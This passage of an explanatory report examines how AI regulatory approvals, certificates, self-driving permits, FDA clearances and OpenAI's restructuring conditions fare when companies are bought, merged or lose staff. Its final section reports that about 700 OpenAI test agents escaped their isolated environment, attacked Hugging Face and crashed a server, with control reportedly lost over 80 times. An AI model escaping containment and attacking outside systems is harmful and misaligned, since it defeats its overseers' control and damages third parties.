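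For some small companies, the purchase itself triggers the review. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized enterprises simplify parts of their quality management system, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises (broadly, an enterprise is linked if another one controls it). A thirty-person maker of face-recognition software loses that option when Orrin buys it. It must then expand its procedures and, because this changes an approved system, submit the new version to its notified body. Lawmakers presumably wrote the condition to stop large groups from claiming relief meant for small firms, not to regulate takeovers. The condition doesn't affect Tamarack, which has 400 employees and is too large to qualify for the relief.

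The Omnibus also requires more companies to report changes. Until this year, the Act did not apply points 3 and 5 of Annex VII, on quality management and audits, to Annex I products such as medical devices, which are certified under separate EU laws. The amended Article 43(3) applies both points to these products.

If Orrin buys the video system alone and puts its own name on it, it is unclear under the Act whether Tamarack's certificate still applies. Neither Article 44 nor Annex VII contains a procedure for transferring a certificate. Orrin could argue that a new label is not a substantial modification and that Tamarack's assessment therefore still holds. But the certificate names Tamarack, the notified body approved only Tamarack's procedures, and Orrin, as provider, must have its own quality management system. The better reading is that Orrin needs approval of that system and a certificate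 in its own name, though the notified body could reuse much of Tamarack's technical file.

The Omnibus exempts systems that reach the market before the new duties start, until their design changes significantly. Further copies of the same type and model are also exempt. The exemption depends on the design, so a sale does not end it. Orrin could buy an older video system in 2029 and keep selling it unchanged without ever having it assessed. However, providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

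### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models that Tamarack trains, needs no certificate under the Act. Its provider must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. A model and a system built on it can have different providers, as the law firm CMS notes in its guide *General-purpose AI models*, and each provider then has its own duties.

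Article 25 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not determine who is responsible for a model after a sale. The general definition of a provider fits a buyer of weights imperfectly. Orrin neither developed the model nor had it developed, and it may not be "placing on the market" a model that Tamarack has already released, because the term means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, considers the related case of a company that licenses a model and fine-tunes it. The Commission's guidelines treat such a company as a new provider if its fine-tuning uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. Below that threshold, the original provider appears to remain responsible. Orrick notes that the company nevertheless becomes responsible if it markets the modified model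 under its own name or trademark, an exception the guidelines take from the Commission's handbook on product rules.

That exception would cover Orrin in the example from New York, where it fine-tunes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, using another 2 × 10^24. The extra training is less than 1% of the original, so it would not make Orrin a provider in the EU, but selling the result as an Orrin model probably would. If Orrin kept Tamarack's name on the model, responsibility might stay with Tamarack, which no longer has the weights. Orrick warns of a similar gap, in which the new training may change the model's biases and risks but nobody in the chain updates the documentation.

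Many providers meet their duties through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign individual chapters, and xAI signed only the one on safety and security. Signing the Code binds a company less than holding a certificate does. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one does not create a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. Signatories gain a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, provided that the Commission has assessed the code as adequate. Other providers must demonstrate compliance by other means. The Commission also monitors whether participants achieve the Code's objectives, but breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself an offence under the Act.

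The Act's rules on codes do not transfer a signature to a successor. After a share purchase, Tamarack is still the signatory, although Orrin's managers could presumably have it withdraw, since it joined voluntarily. After an asset purchase, Orrin owns the model but has made no commitment under the code. A merger into Orrin is harder to classify. Company law normally transfers contracts to the surviving company, but a signature to a voluntary code is not clearly a contract. The Commission could remove this doubt by asking every successor to sign the code itself. If Orrin refused, it would lose a convenient way to show compliance but could still sell the model, because all the Act's duties would continue to apply to the model's provider.

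### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and its German peer Aleph Alpha are about to put some of these rules into practice. Marchandon reported in *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market* that the companies signed a definitive merger agreement on 16 September 2026, subject to regulatory approvals. According to ITPro's *No government or enterprise should have to choose between capable AI*, the deal is expected to close later this year. The combined business will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and will operate everywhere as Cohere.

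Cohere and Aleph Alpha call their deal a merger, but *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) cites a source who says Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha. The difference would matter for an approval that names Aleph Alpha. The company's approvals, and any signature it has given to the Code of Practice, still have a holder if it survives as a subsidiary, but may not if Cohere absorbs it.

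Responsibility for the products depends more on the shared name than on the legal form of the deal. Once Aleph Alpha's systems carry Cohere's name, Cohere becomes the provider of any that are high-risk when the duties begin. The timing makes this easy for Cohere. If the deal closes in 2026, the companies can relabel everything about a year before the first duties start, and systems put on the market before the duties start need no assessment until their design changes significantly. The 2030 deadline would apply to Aleph Alpha's work for governments.

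The merger could also change who supervises the products. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group) as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. Marchandon says Aleph Alpha has moved from frontier models to software that integrates AI into organisations. If it built such software on Cohere's models, a national authority would supervise the software before the merger and the AI Office afterwards. Some systems would stay with national authorities, including those for critical infrastructure and those that police forces provide.

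When the AI Office investigates a company, it can accept the company's commitments and make them binding, then reopen the case if any fact behind its decision changes materially. The Act's certificate rules include no equivalent power. The Office could, for example, review a commitment that relied on an independent safety team if a buyer dissolved the team. A company that breaks a binding commitment can face fines and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

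Aleph Alpha will take Cohere's name, but two of its managers will take senior posts at Cohere. Co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer will become Cohere's chief operating officer, and co-founder Samuel Weinbach will become its chief research officer, according to ITPro. Because the takeover will change the head of research at the buyer, and not only the company being bought, anyone who relies on Cohere's own approvals has some reason to review them. Cohere's announcement (2026) promises governance safeguards, but it ties them to digital sovereignty, meaning customers' and countries' control over their technology, rather than to how the company tests its models.

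### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Tamarack's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 does not depend on any of this law. The standard, published in December 2023, requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and the organisation to assess how its systems affect people, select controls and audit itself. An auditor checks whether Tamarack has suitable procedures and follows them, but the standard sets no test that a model must pass. There is usually a full audit every three years and a shorter one each year between.

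A certificate's scope can also be much narrower than the company. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four of its AI services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself satisfy the EU AI Act. VDE says a separate draft standard, prEN 18286, turns the Act's quality management duties into detailed requirements. Tamarack could hold the certificate and still fail its notified body's examination.

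### What certified companies must report

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets the rules on reporting changes. Clause 8.5.3 requires certifiers to oblige their clients to report, without delay, changes that could affect the management system, such as changes in ownership, legal status, or key managerial, decision-making or technical staff. The certification rules of IECEx, an international scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, contain a very similar duty and also list ownership and key managers as examples. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for certifiers of AI management systems, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors need to know.

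The certifier must then "take action as appropriate", which gives it wide discretion. PJR, a commercial certifier, explains in *Beyond Audit* (2022) that its response depends on the change and can include an audit at short notice. In PJR's experience, purely legal changes seldom affect a certificate, but changes in staff, procedures or the scope of the business usually do.

New York's disclosure rule, by contrast, mainly covers who owns a developer rather than who works there. The difference is clearest after a licence-and-hire deal, when Tamarack's state filing needs little more than new contact names, but Tamarack has to tell its certifier at once that its key staff have left. The voluntary certificate is the only one of Tamarack's three original approvals whose rules require it to report the loss of key staff.

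The report may not lead to anything. The person whose job was to notify the certifier may have left for Orrin too. Tamarack pays the certifier and can take its business elsewhere, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Customers do not see the report, so they may learn of the problem only if the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate.

After a share purchase, the certified company must report its change of ownership, so the certifier should learn about Orrin well before the next yearly audit. If PJR's practice is typical, the certifier will probably do little at that point. The company must report again if Orrin replaces the managers or dissolves the team, and this second report is the one likely to prompt an audit.

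When certifiers speak of "transferring" a certificate, they usually mean that a client is changing certifier. If Tamarack changes certifier, the new one reviews the existing certificate and past audit reports. If they are in order, it takes over the certification without repeating the whole audit. The earlier evidence still applies because the organisation has not changed.

The evidence behind Tamarack's certificate may not cover anyone at Orrin, so how much of it a certifier can reuse depends on what Tamarack transfers. If Tamarack transfers its entire business to a new legal entity, with the same staff, offices and procedures, a certifier can confirm that little has changed and issue the certificate in the new name. If Orrin buys only the weights, it needs a full audit of its own.

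UKAS, which oversees certifiers in Britain, applies the same distinction to them. Its *Change of ownership, name or legal entity* separates a new controlling owner from a new legal entity, and asks certifiers to give notice before either change. If a certifier does not, UKAS may suspend or withdraw its accreditation, the official recognition that it is competent to certify others. If Orrin bought the firm that audits Tamarack, and that firm held British accreditation, UKAS would expect the firm to give notice before the sale.

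## Self-driving permits and AI medical device clearances

Tamarack can release a language model in New York before any official has assessed it, and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is voluntary. By contrast, developers of self-driving cars and medical software often need government approval before their products reach the road or the clinic. California issues its self-driving permits to companies, and its rules contain no procedure for transferring one to a buyer. The FDA lets a buyer take over a clearance together with the device.

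### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three permits for self-driving vehicles. A drivered testing permit lets a company test on public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat. A driverless testing permit lets it test with that seat empty, and a deployment permit lets it operate outside a testing programme. The DMV rewrote the rules for all three in 2026. The rules may change again. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, the state's Teamsters union has vowed legal action and leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn them.

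Among other requirements, a company must drive a minimum number of miles under one permit before it can apply for the next. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 miles with a test driver before a company can apply to test an ordinary car without one. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before the company can apply to deploy that car driverless. For heavy goods vehicles, each minimum is 500,000 miles, most of which the company may drive outside California.

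With each application, the company also describes its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover the company's safety management system, including how it sets safety policy, manages risks and checks that its precautions work. The company must also give examples of safety incidents it detected and explain how it dealt with them. Officials can learn more from this about how a company treats risk than from anything in Tamarack's New York filing.

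A deployment permit belongs to a company, but it also specifies the vehicle's make and model, the kinds of road and the areas where it may drive, and the hours when it may do so. The company must also hold an ordinary vehicle manufacturer's licence, and the DMV can suspend the deployment permit immediately if that licence is suspended or revoked.

The definition of a manufacturer includes both the developer of self-driving technology and anyone who modifies a vehicle by installing it, which closes a gap that New York's law leaves open. If Orrin bought finished driving software and installed it in its own cars, it would need permits even though it had not trained any models itself.

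### What a new owner changes

Suppose that Rowan, another invented company, runs 200 driverless taxis in San Francisco under a deployment permit, and Orrin buys all its shares. The permit stays with Rowan. Rowan must tell the DMV within ten business days if its name, contact details or remote staff change. It needs approval in advance if it wants to do any of the following:

- change the vehicle's level of automation
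- drive on a new type of road
- raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour
- enter a new area
- remove a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- add a make or model
- change its days or hours of operation

Neither set of changes includes a new owner, a new chief engineer or a smaller safety team. As of March 2024, California's testing rule, *Manufacturer's Testing Permit Application* in the California Code of Regulations, already required notice of a new name. Several self-driving companies had changed hands by then, but the DMV's 2026 rewrite kept that requirement without adding one to report a new owner.

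The DMV reviews testing permits more regularly than deployment permits. A testing permit lasts two years, and a company must describe its safety case again to renew it, so the new owner's practices come up for review within that time. A deployment permit lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company surrenders it.

A growing company will face review anyway, because each of the seven changes requires an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, another 25,000 miles of testing. If Rowan expands to a new city every year, the DMV will see its safety management system every year. A company that has lost its engineers is the kind that most needs a new safety case, but it is unlikely to expand, so the DMV may have no occasion to ask for one.

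The DMV can also act between applications. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes a power to limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it drives. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It has less power to discover that a hazard is developing, because its formal requests for information concern incidents, and the dissolution of a safety team is unlikely to count as one. The deployment rules also broadly allow suspension for any good cause to find an unreasonable risk. But the wording of that provision, apparently carried over from the testing rules, refers to "autonomous vehicle testing", so Rowan could argue that it does not apply to a deployed fleet.

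Some permit conditions would quickly expose a loss of staff. Since July 2026, an applicant for a deployment permit for driverless cars must certify that its staff will answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. It must also direct its cars away from an area within two minutes of an emergency message. Test drivers and remote drivers need permits that attach to them personally, in addition to the company's permit, and the company must certify that each test driver has completed its training programme.

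Rowan would therefore break the rules at the first emergency call if a licence-and-hire deal took all its remote staff, but it could comply for some time if the deal took the software engineers and left the call centre. The rules do more to ensure that a company keeps the staff who run its current service than the staff who will keep its software safe in future.

### Buying the cars or the software

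If Orrin buys only Rowan's cars and software, it needs its own permits. The testing rules let only the manufacturer "to whom the permit was issued" renew a testing permit. On the natural reading, Orrin also cannot count Rowan's test miles toward a deployment permit, because the applicant must certify that it has done the testing itself.

A well-funded buyer could cover the required mileage without much difficulty. With 20 cars each driving 100 miles a day, Orrin could complete both sets of 50,000 miles in 50 days. With 20 lorries each driving 400 miles a day, it would need 125 days for the million miles required of heavy vehicles. Orrin would find it harder to write a convincing safety case for software that somebody else built. Orrin would have to explain how the system fails, how its designers tested it and what they learned from past incidents, and much of that knowledge may have stayed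 with Rowan's engineers.

The California DMV also generally lets a company sell a used test vehicle for further self-driving use only to a manufacturer that holds a testing permit. There are exceptions, such as for museums, research institutions, and a manufacturer that built the vehicle and fitted the technology itself. The restriction covers vehicles and their major parts but does not mention software. Orrin could therefore buy the code before it had a permit, but could not use it to drive on public roads until it had one.

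Private owners of self-driving cars have more to lose in such a deal. The maker must tell them that they can use the car only while the maker of the driving system holds a valid deployment permit. If Rowan sold its software to Orrin and surrendered its permit, owners could lose the self-driving function until Orrin obtained a permit covering their cars. The permit holder must notify owners when the DMV suspends, revokes or restricts its permit, but that duty does not expressly cover a voluntary surrender.

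### Zoox, Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise

Three real deals show how much a deal's legal form matters. All three predate the 2026 rules, so the discussion below applies the current rules to the same kinds of deal.

Amazon bought Zoox, a robotaxi developer, in 2020 and kept it as a subsidiary under its own name. Under the current rules, no one would have to report the new owner after a purchase like this, and a subsidiary that already held a permit could keep testing the next day. The DMV would not have to approve any change, even if the parent set a tight launch date and replaced the head of safety.

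In December 2020, Uber and Aurora, a rival developer, announced the sale of Uber's self-driving unit to Aurora, which combined two engineering teams. If the unit in such a sale is a separate company with its own permit, the buyer can acquire the company and the permit stays in place. If the seller holds the permit itself, the seller keeps it, and the buyer would have to bring the cars and drivers under its own permit. A revised application for testing with a driver costs $70 and lists each added driver and vehicle, including the vehicle's software version. The drivers must also complete the buyer's training programme.

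That application shows the DMV who will sit in the test cars, but not which of the two safety teams will decide when a car is ready. After a merger of rivals, the choice of team may matter more. The next safety case should identify that team, but in drivered testing the DMV might not see the document until the buyer's permit comes up for renewal.

Cruise had no outside buyer, because General Motors already owned most of it. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business and decided to move the technical staff into its own work on driver assistance. In a reorganisation like this, the subsidiary's permit does not pass to the parent, but the parent may not need one. The DMV's rules cover only systems that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring, so they exclude ordinary driver assistance. If the parent later used the same engineers to develop a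 self-driving car, it would have to apply for a permit in its own name.

This is a disadvantage for the regulator as well as the company. Cruise's engineers took years of experience operating robotaxis with them, but a permit system based on companies has no way to record that experience. A parent that hires the whole team is treated as the same kind of applicant as a newcomer with no experience, although the experienced team should find it easier to write the safety case.

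Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more weight on the company behind the car. The authorised entity, which is responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, must be of good repute, of good financial standing and capable of carrying out its duties. In a sale, a rich buyer improves the entity's finances, and the entity's own record stays the same even if the buyer has a poor record elsewhere. But its capability may fall within weeks if the engineers dislike the new owner and leave. An official who checked only the accounts after the sale could conclude that the entity had become stronger. The capability test is the most useful of the three for a change of control, provided that somebody applies it again afterwards and looks at the staff.

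### How a device clearance passes to a buyer

The FDA's 2025 draft explains why Orrin can take over the clearance for Tamarack's X-ray software without a new 510(k). The duty to notify the agency applies to someone who proposes to begin selling a device, and a buyer continues the sale of a device that is already on the market. Orrin would need a new 510(k) if it made a significant change to the device's design, components, method of manufacture or intended use, as Tamarack would have.

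A clearance can have only one holder at a time. If Orrin is new to the device business, it must register within 30 days of starting and list the software under its original clearance number. It may also have to change the name on the label. But if Orrin already makes medical devices, the draft lets it report the new listing in the yearly window from 1 October to 31 December. After a purchase on 2 January 2027, the software might therefore not be listed under Orrin's name until almost a year later.

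The delay matters because the FDA uses this database to find the company that must recall a dangerous device. If the X-ray software started to miss tumours in March, officials might contact Tamarack first. Tamarack should have updated its own entry by then, but a company that has just sold its main product may be slow to do so.

The FDA does not require its approval of the buyer. *The FDA Provides Clarity on Transferring a 510(k) Clearance* (Trigg, Cristales and Nguyen, 2025) notes that, unlike several other kinds of FDA authorisation, a 510(k) clearance can be transferred without notice or consent within a set time before or after the transfer. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the agency has historically declined responsibility for tracking transfers, and advises buyers to get a warranty that the seller owns the clearance and has not already transferred it. Device makers have asked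 the FDA to make the draft clearer and more consistent, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The holder can write the specifications and hire a contract manufacturer to make the device, which the manufacturer then lists under the holder's number. Another company can also relabel the device and distribute it under its own name, using the same number. Orrin could therefore sell the X-ray software as an Orrin product while Tamarack remained the holder. Under the EU AI Act, putting its name on a high-risk system would make Orrin the provider.

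These arrangements could keep the X-ray software going after a licence-and-hire deal. Tamarack would remain the holder and pay its former engineers, now at Orrin, to maintain the product. That could work well because the people who know the software would still look after it. But Tamarack would be legally responsible for work it no longer had the staff to check, and Orrin could move the engineers to another project when the contract ended.

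In 2025, RadNet, which runs medical imaging centres in the US, bought iCAD, which makes software for finding signs of breast cancer in mammograms. In a deal like this, the acquired company keeps its clearances. If the parent later moves the products to another subsidiary, that subsidiary then holds the clearances and takes on the registration and listing duties.

A buyer like RadNet is unusual because it also uses this kind of software. It may monitor the product better than an independent maker could, because it has a direct interest in accurate results and its centres can compare the software's output with radiologists' readings and later biopsy results. A financial investor with no clinics would take over the same clearance on the same terms.

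### Whether an approval should follow the product

Attaching an approval to the product makes good sense when the product stays the same. A thermometer that has been shown to be accurate is just as accurate under a new owner. This kind of approval also helps when a maker fails. If Tamarack went bankrupt, another company could buy the X-ray software and support it, whereas owners of a self-driving car in California might have to wait for the rescuing company to get a permit.

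X-ray software can become less accurate without any change to its code. Suppose it finds 90 of every 100 tumours when the FDA clears it. A hospital then installs new scanners that produce slightly different images, and the figure drops to 80. The device itself hasn't been modified, so it doesn't need a new 510(k). Tamarack's old team might have noticed the drop, because it compared results from each hospital every month. If Orrin dismissed that team and stopped the comparisons, the clearance would still be valid, but the software would miss ten more of every 100 tumours.

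The software may need retraining to correct this, which the rules allow. A maker can ask the FDA to clear a predetermined change control plan. Modifications that follow the plan need no new review, as with planned changes under the EU AI Act. The plan probably passes to a buyer with the clearance, since it concerns the same device. Orrin's engineers could then retrain the software under the plan, although they created neither.

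How safe that is depends on how much of the old team's work is written into the plan. The plan might require every new version to find at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed set of 2,000 scans, with a limit on false alarms. A competent new team could apply that test as well as the old team. But if the plan says that experienced staff will review unusual errors and decide whether to release the update, its value depends on who those staff are. They may have learned from years of complaints which errors indicate a serious fault, and the clearance does not require them to stay.

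The FDA regulates the holder of a clearance as well as the device. A new holder takes on the legal duties that come with the product, and officials can act if it neglects them, so Orrin cannot abandon the software while continuing to sell it. But the duties begin when Orrin takes over, and nobody checks beforehand whether it can meet them. The EU will go somewhat further from August 2028, when the AI Act's duty to submit intended changes in a quality management system extends to high-risk medical devices.

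The California DMV deals with updates more directly, by making a company certify that it will update its driving system as necessary to improve safety, and before any relevant change in traffic law takes effect. If a city's lower speed limit near schools takes effect on 1 September, Rowan must update its cars before then to follow it. The company must also have a process for keeping its maps current. A privately owned car may not drive itself until it has received the available updates. A company therefore needs working engineers to meet these requirements, but the DMV does not ask whether its engineers have left.

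| Event | California deployment permit | FDA 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer acquires the holder's shares | Stays with the holder | Stays with the holder |
| A buyer acquires only the product | Buyer needs its own permit | Passes to the buyer if the device is not significantly changed |
| The engineers leave | Stays valid, but the holder must still supply updates | Stays valid, but the holder keeps its legal duties |
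| Traffic law or hospital equipment changes | Holder must update the system for the new law | No new 510(k) while the device stays the same |

The FDA's rule makes hospitals less likely to lose a useful medical device because its maker has sold it. California's rule makes it less likely that self-driving cars will stay on the road with nobody responsible for updating them, but customers can lose the product for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

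A regulator could combine them by letting the approval follow the product only if the buyer shows it can maintain the product. Before the sale, Orrin might have to name the people who will monitor the X-ray software, run one update under the seller's supervision and reproduce the seller's test results. The old approval could stay in force in the meantime so that hospitals could keep using the software. The check would take little work if the team moves with the product, but more if the team has left, because the buyer would first have to learn how the product works.

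The same check would have to apply to share purchases to be of much use, because Orrin could otherwise avoid it by buying Tamarack's shares and dismissing the engineers a month later. If the approval is attached to the product, the regulator has no obvious way to detect this, because the product still has the same holder. The regulator would need a separate rule requiring the holder to report the maintenance team's departure, similar to the one ISO certifiers have.

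## OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's stock-market listing

None of the AI rules described so far would let an official make Orrin's purchase of Tamarack conditional on a safety promise. Two state attorneys general did obtain such promises from OpenAI when it reorganised in October 2025. They had this power because a charity controlled OpenAI and state law makes them responsible for supervising charities. Anthropic, which is now preparing to sell shares to the public, has never been a charity and had to design its own protections against a change of control. The senior managers at both companies stayed while the legal form or the owners changed.

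### OpenAI before and after October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for its models, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, in return for a share of profits capped at 100 times its initial investment, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. In late 2024, other investors provided $6.6 billion, which would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, with shares and no cap on profits.

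OpenAI's first plan would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, ran a separate investigation. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with the law and would continue to do so. It changed the plan that year. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders'. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control.

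The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI Group was about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft received roughly 27%, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The nonprofit also holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. A 26% stake would not normally give its owner that much control. If OpenAI Group issued new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, the nonprofit's stake would fall to 23.4%, but it would still appoint every director.

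### What the attorneys general required

Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, and OpenAI accepted conditions in return, but neither tested its models or licensed the company. Jennings recorded her conditions in a statement of no objection, and Bonta's are in a signed memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025).

The main safety body is the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can observe all its board meetings. The memorandum names Zico Kolter as the first chair. The nonprofit can replace him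 without asking either attorney general to approve his successor, so this is not an approval tied to a particular person.

The committee's authority dates from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, a year before the restructuring. The conditions ensured that the committee kept this authority under the new legal form. An official with power over a transaction can therefore preserve existing safety commitments, even without a law on AI safety. Jennings relied on her role representing the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and Bonta relied on California's charitable trust law.

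On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. For example, if delaying a model by three months would make it safer but cost $2 billion in sales, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the safety gain against the lost sales, but OpenAI Group's directors must ignore the lost sales. The rule is in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, so it binds whoever sits on the board.

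The rule's scope is less clear. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, notes that "safety and security issues" include everything the committee does and decides, so the directors cannot treat a release as purely commercial once the committee has taken it up. OpenAI has not publicly explained what else the phrase covers.

The mission is also open to interpretation. The Conversation reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. The filing does not change the directors' duty, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Jennings describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. A director who wanted a quick release could still argue that humanity benefits from having the model sooner.

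Other conditions concern later changes. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to OpenAI Group's mission
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

A notice that omits material facts does not count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and Jennings receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. New York's AI office, by comparison, may not learn of a purchase until the day it closes.

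### What a sale would do to the conditions

The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. Many of its promises concern what OpenAI Group will do, but the company is not a party, so the nonprofit has to use its control of the company to keep those promises. The attorney general could argue that the promises also bind OpenAI Group, because the memorandum defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries. But another clause limits the terms to the parties.

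Suppose Orrin offers to buy OpenAI Group. Before the sale could go ahead, the nonprofit would have to notify Bonta and then approve it in writing. The nonprofit could also give up its Class N shares. The memorandum leaves that decision to the nonprofit's board. The table shows what would happen to the main conditions if the nonprofit gave up the shares.

| Condition | Whom it binds | After a sale to Orrin |
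|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints OpenAI Group's directors | OpenAI Group, through the Class N shares | Ends when the nonprofit gives up the shares |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Whoever is a director of OpenAI Group | Continues until Orrin amends the certificate |
| The committee can halt releases | The nonprofit, and OpenAI Group by contract | Depends on the contract, which is not public |
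| The committee's chair is not a director of OpenAI Group | The nonprofit and whoever is chair | Continues, but means little if the committee loses its authority |
| 21 days' notice of a change of control | The nonprofit | Gives no warning of later sales by Orrin |

The memorandum describes the committee's authority as covering the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". OpenAI Group would no longer be a controlled affiliate after the sale, so the committee could halt a release only if its contract with OpenAI Group still allowed it to.

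The memorandum doesn't expressly let the attorney general veto a sale. It lets him recover the cost of "making the determination", which implies that he decides something, but it doesn't specify what. If he objected, he would probably have to persuade the nonprofit's board or go to court. He could argue that the directors owe duties to the mission and the public, and that giving up control over safety is hard to reconcile with those duties. OpenAI could reply that the proceeds would let the nonprofit do more good through grants.

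An asset purchase would avoid more of the conditions. If Orrin bought only the models, the nonprofit would still have to approve the sale of material assets. But the rule on directors would apply only to OpenAI Group, so Orrin's directors could weigh safety against profit. A licence-and-hire deal might not need the nonprofit's approval. If Orrin took a non-exclusive licence and most of OpenAI's safety researchers resigned to join it, OpenAI Group would not obviously have sold anything. The committee could still halt releases, but it would have few safety researchers left to advise it on which ones were dangerous.

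The people who direct OpenAI can also change without a sale, because the nonprofit's directors control the company through the nonprofit. The 21-day rule does not cover new directors. Two new directors joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company in July 2026.

### The first year under the conditions

Some critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion, that the committee formally requested two delays to models and caused others by asking for more information. He also said that nobody pushed back. This testimony weakens Weissman's objection, but Kolter did not explain which risks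 prompted the delays or how long they lasted.

A September assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026) found or presumed that OpenAI was complying with most of the conditions. Its main concern was staffing. OpenAI Group must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the coalition found no public sign that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety". A committee that relies on the company for information can stop a release it knows is dangerous, but it may never learn that the company has misjudged a release's risks.

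The two boards also overlap. Both attorneys general required that, within a year, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners, notes that the nonprofit's other nine directors still sit on both boards. It also says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years. None of the conditions protects a safety team below board level.

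The hardest test came in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. The committee could have intervened, because its authority covers development as well as releases, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

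Not For Private Gain also criticises OpenAI for having two safety frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally and commits the company to stop development at critical levels of capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. California can penalise OpenAI only for breaching the narrower framework. The attorneys general did not make either framework a condition, so OpenAI can amend both. The committee can still demand more than the frameworks require.

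On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the nonprofit and OpenAI Group over the attack. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety and alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit also seeks $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, so the order to change would matter far more.

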